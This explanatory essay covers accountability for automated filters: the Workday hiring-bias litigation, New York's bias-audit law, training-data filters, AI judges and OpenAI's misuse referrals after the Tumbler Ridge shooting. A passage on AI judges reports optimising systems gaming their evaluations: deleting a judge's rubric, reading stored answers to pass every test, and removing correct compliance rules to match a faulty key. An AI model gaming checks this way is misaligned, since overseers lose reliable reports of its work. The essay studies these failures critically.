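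The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin rejected this and treated Workday as directly liable for its own part in the screening (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also let one plaintiff pursue a claim over asthma and a history of cancer. That plaintiff alleges that hiring software can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of ill health.

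### Who was scored?

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. According to BIN 1230, which draws on a Reuters report, their main argument is that Workday uses information about employers' existing workforces to train its AI to recognise desirable applicants, so the software may reproduce the biases of earlier hiring. They say this disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also say that rejections within hours suggest nobody read the applications. They call Workday "a primary gateway" to the job market, so a biased model there could disadvantage the same person at one employer after another. Workday disputes the claim about training and says that its tools assess only qualifications.

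Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that because recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent.

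Lin had considered an earlier version of this argument in 2025. She reasoned that a policy can affect some branches of an organisation more than others and still be a single policy, and that all the applicants shared the question of whether Workday's AI disadvantaged people over 40. But she was applying a lenient standard at that point and said Workday could return with evidence. If the features work differently, the plaintiffs will have trouble proving a single effect across all of them.

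Workday also argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says the plaintiffs' written statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a long run of rejections as proof, since most of the employers in those statements weren't using the features. It is much weaker as evidence that the features are fair. Suppose a biased tool cuts an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. Out of 100 applications, 96 would fail without the tool and 98 with it. Both would feel like constant rejection to the applicant, even though the tool had halved their interviews.

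Many of the 15,000 probably did receive a score somewhere. If 112 in every 612 employers use the feature, a person who applies to 20 employers at random has about a 98% chance of reaching at least one that uses it. Real applicants don't choose at random, and an employer may not use the feature for every job, so the true chance could be much lower. Even someone who almost certainly received a score can't tell which application it was attached to.

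Workday is in a better position to find out. In 2025 it told the court that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can retrieve the score an applicant received. Its contracts restrict access to applicants' personal data but make an exception for court orders. The evidence may therefore be missing mainly because of which records the plaintiffs obtained, rather than because of what happened to their applications.

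The age claim has a similar problem. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. If the plaintiffs cannot show by the hearing on 9 March 2027 that older applicants got worse scores, the claim will be at serious risk of failing, even if their suspicion is reasonable.

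### Whether agency law closes the circle

*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes a chain in which "every participant can point one step away" from the decision. The vendor points to the employer, and the employer points to the tool. The applicant can't challenge the vendor or the employer without knowing whether the tool produced a score and what the recruiter did with it.

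American law mostly stops employers and vendors from escaping liability by blaming each other. An employer is liable for a discriminatory result whether it built the tool or bought it, and on Lin's reading a vendor that takes over part of the hiring is liable too. Connecticut has gone further. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since October 2026.

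Workday told Fortune (2025), and has since repeated, that customers "maintain full control" of hiring. That is therefore only a partial answer, because being able to switch a feature off doesn't give a customer control over how it separates "fair" from "low". An employer that configures the tool carelessly can't blame Workday for everything either. The agent theory lets a court hold each of them responsible for its own part.

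It also gives vendors a reason to look more like the spreadsheet maker. A vendor could require every customer to choose its own criteria and press the button that sends the rejections, while the vendor's model still determined who ranked near the top. The May 2025 ruling partly addresses this, because a low score that reaches the employer is enough even if a person at the employer makes the rejection official. But only one trial judge has applied the theory to Workday, and no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

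Getting evidence is harder than determining who is liable. Agency law determines who is liable once an applicant has shown that the software disadvantaged a protected group, but it doesn't help the applicant find out that software was involved. It also doesn't cover a filter that is bad without being discriminatory. The warehouse applicant whose score fell because she had spent two years caring for her father would have to connect her career gap with sex, disability or some other protected characteristic. If the filter had marked her down because it misread the layout of her CV, she would probably have no claim.

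### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is meant to make information about automated hiring tools public before anyone sues. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. Mills puts the fines at up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

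The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A recruiter who opens only the "strong" files is relying on the output alone for every other applicant. But the employer can say that its recruiters consider many factors and that the label is just one of them. Because the employer initially decides whether the law applies, it may conclude that it doesn't need an audit if it describes its human review generously enough.

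In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, and the researchers named this uncertainty "null compliance".

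The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because applicants who never received a notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

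Even an employer that complies may reveal little about its discarded cases. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case. For tools that produce scores, the rules compare how often each group scores above the median, whereas a recruiter may read only the top tenth. With invented figures:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
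| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Scored above the median | 510 | 490 | 0.96 |
| Among the 200 whose files the recruiter opens | 130 | 70 | **0.54** |

The published audit would show almost equal treatment, even though recruiters would be about half as likely to read a woman's application as a man's. To detect this gap, an auditor would need to know where recruiters actually stop reading, and that point can differ between vacancies.

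Sellers describes a related Stanford finding that a tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Montgomery reports that the European Parliament voted in June 2026 to postpone Europe's requirements for hiring tools, including the AI Act's rules on human oversight, until December 2027.

### The suit against Eightfold

In another lawsuit, job applicants are trying to get around the problem of proof. They sued Eightfold AI, a hiring platform, in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law about the files that companies compile on people. According to Marbella, they argue that Eightfold in effect compiled credit reports on applicants and used them to rank candidates. The act restricts how companies use such reports and requires them to check that the information is accurate, disclose it to the person concerned and correct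 what that person disputes.

The applicants would have to persuade a court that a ranking of job candidates is the kind of report the act covers, which depends on the product rather than on who was hired. They would not have to show that Eightfold's rankings disadvantaged any protected group. The act could then help people whom Mobley's case leaves out, such as somebody whose score fell because the software had recorded the wrong job title. But the right to correct facts in a file would not let applicants challenge the threshold, so someone with an accurate file could still rank 51st when the recruiter reads only 50.

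## Training data, AI graders and alerts inside AI companies

AI companies also use models to select the text that new models learn from, grade the answers those new models give, and pick out the few users whose conversations staff should read. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who at least knows they applied, someone whose web page was dropped by a training filter doesn't know the page was scored.

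### Scoring the web for educational value

FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of web text for training language models. The AI company Hugging Face made it by filtering FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *The FineWeb Datasets*:

1. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, read almost half a million pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value.
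2. The developers trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores.
3. The classifier scored the whole collection, which took about 6,000 GPU-hours.
4. The developers kept the pages that scored at least 3 and dropped the rest.

The filter discarded more than nine-tenths of the text, leaving about 1.3 trillion tokens. The large model was the AI judge for the sample, and the classifier imitated its judgments on everything else, because running the large model on every page would have cost far too much.

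The developers told the judge to treat material as "educational" if it suited schoolchildren, because the judge otherwise favoured highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

The developers tested the filter by training one small model on the filtered text and another on unfiltered FineWeb. Filtering raised the share of questions answered correctly from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

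The classifier scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, in a test where an answer counted as correct if it matched the large model's score. The result measures how well the classifier imitates the large model, and is little evidence of whether either can recognise a useful page.

### Who approved the threshold

Hugging Face also released a version of the collection with a threshold of 2, which contains 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the version with a threshold of 3. The developers chose 3 after training test models on data filtered at different thresholds. A higher threshold improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but hurt results on tests of common sense, and 3 gave the best balance.

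The FineWeb-Edu filter is about as open as such filters get. Its developers are named on a paper that gives the threshold and the reason for it. They also released the classifier and the unfiltered collection, so anyone can read a random sample of the discarded text. But a company that trains on FineWeb-Edu also adopts its threshold, perhaps without anyone there discussing it. Companies that build private collections seldom publish their thresholds, and outsiders usually can't find out whether a company keeps an internal record of who chose the number and why.

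Developers have since kept the method but questioned the benchmarks that justify it. The 2025 Gaperon paper, on French and English models whose developers sorted web pages in a similar way, found that filtering for well-written text made the models more fluent but produced disappointing benchmark results. It also warned that quality classifiers can unintentionally favour pages containing benchmark questions. If so, some of the apparent improvement from a strict threshold may come from models having seen those questions in training.

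### Whose writing a filter keeps

OpenAI had used a different kind of quality filter for GPT-3 in 2020. The company trained a classifier to tell favoured sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. A page scored well if it resembled the favoured sources.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not match other sensible standards, including factual accuracy and literary acclaim.

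The filter favored the writing of wealthy teenagers because of the reference texts its developers chose, even if nobody at OpenAI preferred that writing. It would be a stretch to say that the filter wronged the students, since many writers would rather AI companies left their work alone. Any harm comes later and falls on other people, when a model handles some communities' English worse because it was trained on less of it. The study tested the filter rather than a finished model, so it doesn't show how large that effect is. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a different target and may favor different writing.

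GPT-3's filter had one feature that later ones often lack. Instead of a fixed threshold, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a random draw, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A page with score s between 0 and 1 had a chance of being kept equal to

(2 − s)⁻⁹.

A page scoring 0.9 was kept about 42% of the time, and one scoring 0.5 about 2.6% of the time. Even a page scoring 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, because the developers wanted some text that was unlike their reference sources.

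### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Some developers now filter training data for safety as well as quality. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models stayed poor at the subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

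No person reads the documents that such a filter keeps or removes, so both kinds of mistake go unnoticed. A dangerous paper that scores just below the threshold goes into the training data, and the filter may remove a harmless paper on vaccines. In the researchers' results, the benefits of filtering appear to outweigh the losses, but a general benchmark would probably not reveal a loss that only a virologist would notice.

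The decision also differs from FineWeb-Edu's because benchmark scores cannot settle it. Somebody has to decide how much ordinary biology text to give up to keep out one useful page on weapons, and an engineer who tunes the classifier can end up making that judgement alone. A company has a decent reason not to publish the details, since a precise list of the removed material could guide somebody looking for it.

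### AI judges in place of human raters

Once a model has learned from its training text, developers train it further to give better answers. In the early 2020s, they usually began by paying raters to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and used its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model scored far more answers than any rater would see.

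Anthropic replaced some of the human raters with a model in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer provocative requests, criticise its own answers against a written principle and rewrite them, then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the developers used those choices to train the reward model. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness, but they no longer judged which particular answers were harmful.

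Principles of this kind contain words such as "biased" and "legitimate", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat this training as a leading case of ambiguity collapse. Paid raters had to interpret such words too, but when two raters disagreed, the company could ask them why. If an AI judge always picks the same reading, the company has no disagreement to ask about.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, group the uses of AI judges into three: measuring how well a model performs, supplying feedback during training, and labelling or generating data. FineWeb-Edu's scores are an example of the third. A developer who uses a judge to measure performance typically looks at an average score and a few examples, often selected according to the judge's verdicts.

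### The case for AI judges

The main argument for AI judges is that people cannot read enough. A developer who wants to compare 20 versions of a model on 5,000 questions has 100,000 answers to grade. At two minutes each, that is more than 3,300 hours of reading, and the developer may want to repeat the test next week. An AI judge can grade them all overnight. It can also apply the same written instructions to every answer, whereas the raters on a large team have different habits and get tired.

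There is also evidence that the verdicts are reasonable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with human experts on pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

Chehbouni and colleagues don't think this kind of agreement is enough to validate a judge. They distinguish reliability, meaning that a judge gives stable results, from validity, meaning that it measures what its users intend. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is reliable but not valid. Matching human ratings is evidence of validity only if the human ratings are valid, and the researchers cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.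 When human raters are very unsure, a judge's correlation with them can also look better than it should.

One of their examples is SummEval, a collection of article summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5. Later researchers used the collection to test AI judges, but they changed the task:

| | Scale | How the rater or judge saw the summaries |
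|---|---|---|
| Original human raters | 1 to 5 | Five together |
| First later study | 1 to 3 | One at a time |
| Second later study | 1 to 5 and 1 to 100 | One at a time |
| Third later study | 1 to 10, or a choice between two | One at a time or in pairs |

The second study's instructions also described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a word for a speech disorder. A judge whose scores matched the human scores under these conditions was matching answers to a somewhat different question.

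This criticism applies to human raters as much as to AI judges, so it does not justify going back to human raters. But it undermines the claim that a high agreement figure makes human checking unnecessary.

### What developers saw and what had happened

Some faults of AI judges are easy to measure. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order, and it gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. Developers can handle this by running every comparison both ways. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a fault that is harder to correct, in which judges apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

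The consequences become more serious when another program uses the judge's score to decide what to change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running such systems for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. One model rewrote instructions, a judge scored the results, and the system kept whichever version scored best. The developers' figures were sometimes very misleading:

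| What the figures showed | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The judge's average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | The optimiser had deleted the judge's entire rubric |
| Agents passed 100% of their tests | They had read stored answers, and their true pass rate was 68% |
| A set of instructions agreed better with the answer key | One answer was wrong, and the optimiser had deleted correct compliance rules to match it |

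In the first case, the judge was supposed to rate code from 1 to 5, but without a rubric it returned prose with no ratings. The testing software couldn't find a rating, so it filled in a 3 for everything. Human reviewers' ratings averaged closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the judge appeared more accurate without the rubric, even though it had stopped rating the code.

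Wahi writes that "every component behaved as specified". That may be true, but somebody specified that a missing rating should become a 3, and that person made a threshold decision without thinking of it as one. If the program had stopped and reported the missing rating, a developer would have seen the case.

Wahi also rewrote the judge's rubric over six rounds to bring its scores closer to the reference scores. The improvement levelled off, and the only dependable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output. He concludes that a judge's verdict should be advisory, and that simple mechanical checks should be able to overrule its approval. He also recommends planting a few test cases that no honest system could pass, so that a perfect score would be a sign that something is wrong.

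His evidence comes from his own systems. The test suites contained between 9 and 100 cases, and all the models came from one family. This is good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but it doesn't show how often they happen elsewhere. He still calls AI judges "the only scalable option for semantic evaluation".

### When related models write, grade and select

An AI company may use one family of models to write answers, grade them and choose which ones a developer should read. If those models share a weakness, the grading model can miss the errors it causes, and the model that chooses what the developer reads can leave them out.

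Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them bad, and a judge catches half of the bad ones. A developer reads a sample of those 250, finds that the judge was right about nearly all of them, and gains confidence in it, but never reads the 250 it missed. The developer then adds a second judge that also catches half of all bad answers. It will catch 125 of the remaining 250 if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, but none if it makes exactly the same mistakes, in which case the developer will see the two judges agree on every answer.

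Real models fall between these extremes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. So a newer judge may catch more errors overall while adding less as a second opinion.

The answer key used to test an AI judge can also come from a model. Wahi's code-quality test covered 54 collections of code, but senior engineers had scored only 15. He adjusted a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, then used it to score the other 39. For those 39, "agreement with experts" meant agreement with a model adjusted to match them. Wahi acknowledges this and says the alternative was no test at all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related danger they call interpretive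 lock-in, in which a model's first reading of an unclear term becomes the standard because others reuse its output as the correct answer.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that improving the judge cannot solve the problem. In their example, an AI agent asks another model to assess the risk of a task. The second model replies that the risk is high, and the software stores this reply as an observation, as it would a sensor reading or a database figure. They use the term semantic laundering for the way an opinion gains the standing of a fact by passing through software. Their theorem is that if a system treats model replies, sensor readings and database figures alike, and lets them influence which claims it accepts, it will end up using models' claims to justify models' claims.

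The theorem follows largely from the definitions. Romanchuk and Bondar count only observations and externally established rules as real support, which excludes a model's verdict however often it has proved right. But once someone has measured a judge's accuracy on fresh human labels, its verdicts do add outside information, much as a laboratory test does after doctors have checked it against biopsies. Romanchuk and Bondar's practical suggestion, that software should label each item as an observation, a calculation or a model's judgment, doesn't depend on the theorem. With those labels, a developer reading a summary could see that all three of its "confirmations" were model judgments.

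A team that picks the writer, the judge and the judge's rubric, and then announces that its model passed an independent evaluation, is like the department chair who filled a committee with allies. The team is treating the judge as neutral without having established that it is. Most teams probably do this for convenience rather than to hide anything. They could find many of the mistakes the writer and judge share by having people who don't know the judge's verdicts read a few hundred randomly chosen answers, which would take little effort compared with the rest of their work.

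### From a flagged conversation to the police

Filters for dangerous users look for something extremely rare. OpenAI says it scans ChatGPT conversations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, software that matches known harmful files, and other monitoring systems. Staff assess what these tools flag in light of the user's earlier behaviour and pass a "limited subset" of cases on for deeper investigation using structured criteria. That investigation can lead to a police report.

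People need to review alerts because most alerts can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 other users. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. Reporting all of them to the police would be intolerable. But staff who dismiss more than 99 out of every 100 cases may come to expect the next one to be harmless, and they never see the ten attackers the detector missed.

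### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the company had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. OpenAI's statements and O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government make it possible to separate what the software did from what people decided:

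| Event | Software or people |
|---|---|
| A system that scans for misuse detects the account in June 2025 | Software |
| Staff review the account, and OpenAI bans it | People |
| OpenAI considers telling the police and decides against it | People |
| The attacker uses a second account, which the system for spotting returning offenders fails to catch | Software |
| After the attacker's name becomes public, OpenAI finds the second account and gives it to the police | People |

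The first filter flagged the account to staff, so adjusting its threshold would not have changed the decision about the police. A filter did fail to catch the second account, and O'Leary promised to strengthen it. She didn't say in her letter what the second account contained, so the letter doesn't show whether catching it would have led to a warning.

Published versions of OpenAI's referral threshold differ. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the account's activity didn't meet the threshold. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard gives it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary's letter gives it as "credible and imminent planning".

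Staff who found a believable plan in June for an attack the following winter could have reported it under the version with "or", but under the version with "and" they would have had to conclude that it fell short, because the attack wasn't imminent. One of the two versions may just be loose wording in a press statement, but anyone reviewing the decision would need the exact text staff were using that day.

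Who made the decision is also in dispute. O'Leary wrote that "we" did not identify planning that met the threshold, which makes the company answerable but does not identify the individuals responsible. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits filed over the shooting allege that OpenAI's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia's government has also sued the company in California over its failure to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

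If the allegation is true, the reviewers used their judgement well, and somebody above them overruled it for reasons unrelated to the threshold. The statement that the account "didn't meet the threshold" would then be a clear example of responsibility laundering, with a written rule in place of the committee. If the allegation is false, the reviewers applied a strict rule as written, and the people to question are those who wrote it. An internal record of each recommendation and who accepted or rejected it would show which is true, and the courts may obtain one.

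### What OpenAI changed

According to O'Leary's letter, staff can now refer a user who has not discussed a target, method or time if they see a potential risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police.

In her letter of 26 February, she dated the work with outside experts on the new criteria to "several months" earlier. So OpenAI had probably begun to loosen the rule before the attack, when the banned account was already in its files. Her letter doesn't mention a review of other accounts banned under the old rule. Cases a company closed under stricter criteria stay closed unless somebody reopens them.

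The staff in June 2025 did not know how this case would end, and most people who write about violence to a chatbot never hurt anyone. A referral can also have serious consequences before any court has decided what a conversation meant. These are reasons for caution about asking OpenAI to report far more people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, relays a report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. OpenAI had passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over what the man typed but not ChatGPT's replies, which would mean that the investigators were also working from a filtered record.

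OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. As Rijo points out, the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations the 200 came from. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the looser criteria made much difference. The total also excludes cases that staff considered and dismissed, which would have included the Tumbler Ridge account.

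Some of the newest measures need no human reviewer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Staff who later have to judge how dangerous the user is may have less to read because the software ended the conversation early.

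The company will also publish a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to particular measures. Rijo notes that the promised contents don't include the number of accounts banned or of conversations ended automatically, and that OpenAI will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful" enough to share.

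## What a record must contain to keep a filter's choices visible

An investigator who asks why nobody read a particular case needs to know what the filter did with it and why somebody set the filter up to do that. Most systems log at least part of what the filter did, but the reasons for its setup are usually scattered across emails, contracts and people's memories. An organisation therefore needs a case record for every item the filter handles and a decision record for every choice about how the filter works.

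### Two records for one rejected applicant

Take the warehouse applicant who scored 0.74 after two years spent caring for her father. Suppose the filter is an AI judge and the company kept a case record. Her entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Investigator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | CV and form received 3 March, copy stored | What did the filter have to go on? |
| Model and prompt | Vendor's model 4.1, prompt version 12 | Which software and which wording produced the score? |
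| Score | 0.74 | How close did she come? |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 (see decision 17) | What score did she need? |
| Queue position | 318th of 2,000; recruiters stopped at 200 | How many more files would they have had to read? |
| Outcome | Automatic rejection email, 10 March | What happened to her application? |
| Human review | None, 0 seconds | Did a person look, and for how long? |
| Chance of random selection | 1 in 36, not selected | Could a check of the discards have found her? |

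An analyst also needs the last field to weight the results of a random check.

These entries establish that no person opened the file and that 117 other unread applicants ranked above her. They don't explain why the threshold was 0.80 or why a career gap lowered her score. The decision record does:

| Choice | Who made it, and when | Reason | Alternative rejected | Investigator's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
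| Target: resemblance to applicants shortlisted in the past | Vendor; head of recruitment accepted it, 2 February | Vendor's standard product | None considered | What was the filter looking for? |
| Rubric: lower scores after more than a year out of work | Vendor; head of recruitment accepted it, 2 February | Hand checks would take 40 hours | Sending every application with a gap to a recruiter | Did anyone know about the penalty? |
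| Threshold: 0.80 (decision 17) | Head of recruitment, 5 March | About 200 applicants scored higher | 0.70, which 420 applicants reached | Who decided that 0.74 was too low? |
| Staffing: time to read 200 files | Finance director, 12 January | Annual budget | A temporary recruiter for two weeks | Why did recruiters stop at 200? |

An entry of "none considered" or "vendor's default, nobody reviewed it" would help an investigator distinguish neglect from a deliberate choice.

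A moderation queue's effective threshold can change within minutes, so each case record should also include the length of the queue at the time. The record should distinguish a report that a reviewer rejected from one that expired.

### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, give the general version of this idea. They call a system reviewable if the people responsible for it record enough, at every stage, for someone else to examine the whole process later. They divide that process into four stages and twelve steps:

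| Stage | Steps | What the warehouse company would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The contract and the vendor's warning about career gaps |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The vendor's account of which past applications it used |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The threshold, the scores and the rejections |
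| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | The results of rereading 50 discarded applications |

The approach comes from English administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions. Judges in these cases mostly review how an official decided, rather than whether the answer was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and avoided handing the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this method without proposing to hold private companies to those standards. Its advantage is that an investigator rarely needs to understand a model's internal calculations. For example, they can ask whether a career gap is relevant to warehouse work knowing only that the filter used it.

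An incomplete record can mislead readers about where a problem began. A log that begins when a recruiter opens a file leaves out the filter's earlier choices, so every bad hire will look like the recruiter's mistake. This is how a moral crumple zone forms, in which a person takes the blame for failures of an automated system they had little control over.

Organisational choices are often left out of records unintentionally. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases in which staff don't think to record these choices because they don't see them as part of the system. The finance director in the example probably wouldn't expect to appear in a record about an AI filter. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a survey of organisations that run algorithmic systems, found that 87% automatically recorded information about them, and only 15% agreed that they were failing to record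 something they should. But the organisations' own people had largely specified what to record. Their satisfaction shows that the logs met their own needs, but an outside investigator may need other information.

A complete log of clicks doesn't show what the person clicking understood. Farrag and Saber compared 121 documents about AI coding tools with nine events in a programmer's workflow, from assigning a task to releasing the code. The tools' terms make users responsible for checking the code, but the researchers found no record in the documented workflow that would show a user had done so. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, logs that somebody submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change. Other readers retested eight of the study's claims that something was missing and refuted five, so such findings need some caution. Still, the distinction between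 recording an approval and recording a check applies directly to filters. This is why a filter's record should include how long a reviewer had a file open, although a long time proves only that the reviewer could have read it.

### Writing down the value choices

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, discusses the threshold at which software flags a model's answer as unsupported. It calls the choice of threshold an accountability decision because the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Engineers often treat thresholds as technical settings, but *LAAF* says the choice should be justified in writing.

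American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would legally require them to keep a dossier on any AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, test results and limits, list every change, and name the officials who own the system and can authorise changes. The agency would also have to explain how it set any parameter that involves a value judgement, such as which error rates to tolerate. Caputo wants this to guard against "value laundering", in which officials pass off a political choice as a technical result.

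Caputo would also require an agency to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever a model update significantly changes the outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups affected. Similarly, the warehouse company would add a new entry to the decision record when the vendor replaces model 4.1.

A written reason can still be false. The head of recruitment could write "quality of hire" as the reason for the 0.80 and never mention the 200 files. But an investigator could then compare that specific claim with the staffing entry and with emails from the same week.

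### Proving that a rule came first

An organisation that writes its records after a complaint can make up a better reason, or a different threshold. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without requiring the organisation to publish its rule. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. The company writes its rule in a file, d, and picks a long random key, k.
2. It runs both through a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and gets c = H(k, d).
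3. It sends c to a regulator or publishes it. Nobody can work out the rule from c.
4. If a dispute arises, the company hands over d and k. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result is c.

If the company had changed 0.80 to 0.75 in the meantime, the result would no longer match c, and finding another file that gives the same c is practically impossible. The company could still cheat by committing to ten different rules and later revealing the most convenient one, so the regulator must accept only one commitment per vacancy.

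The same technique protects random checks of discarded cases. A company could draw one sample after another until it found one with no errors. To prevent this, it can commit to its numbered list of discards and then pick from the list using a number it doesn't control, such as the result of a later public lottery.

A commitment proves that a rule existed on a certain date, but not that the company applied it to a particular applicant. A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap because it shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* combines the two techniques in a record-keeping system for governments whose rules for access to encrypted data may be secret. Outsiders can check that the records follow the rules, and officials can't backdate an entry. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*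 (2026) uses remote attestation, in which secure hardware vouches for the software that ran. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee a fair rubric or a competent reviewer. Similarly, the warehouse company could prove that it fixed its career-gap penalty in advance and applied it to everyone, without showing that the penalty was fair.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logs. They don't apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. California already has a rule for employers, which its Civil Rights Council adopted in 2025.

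| Rule | Who it binds | Duty | Applies to hiring filters from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
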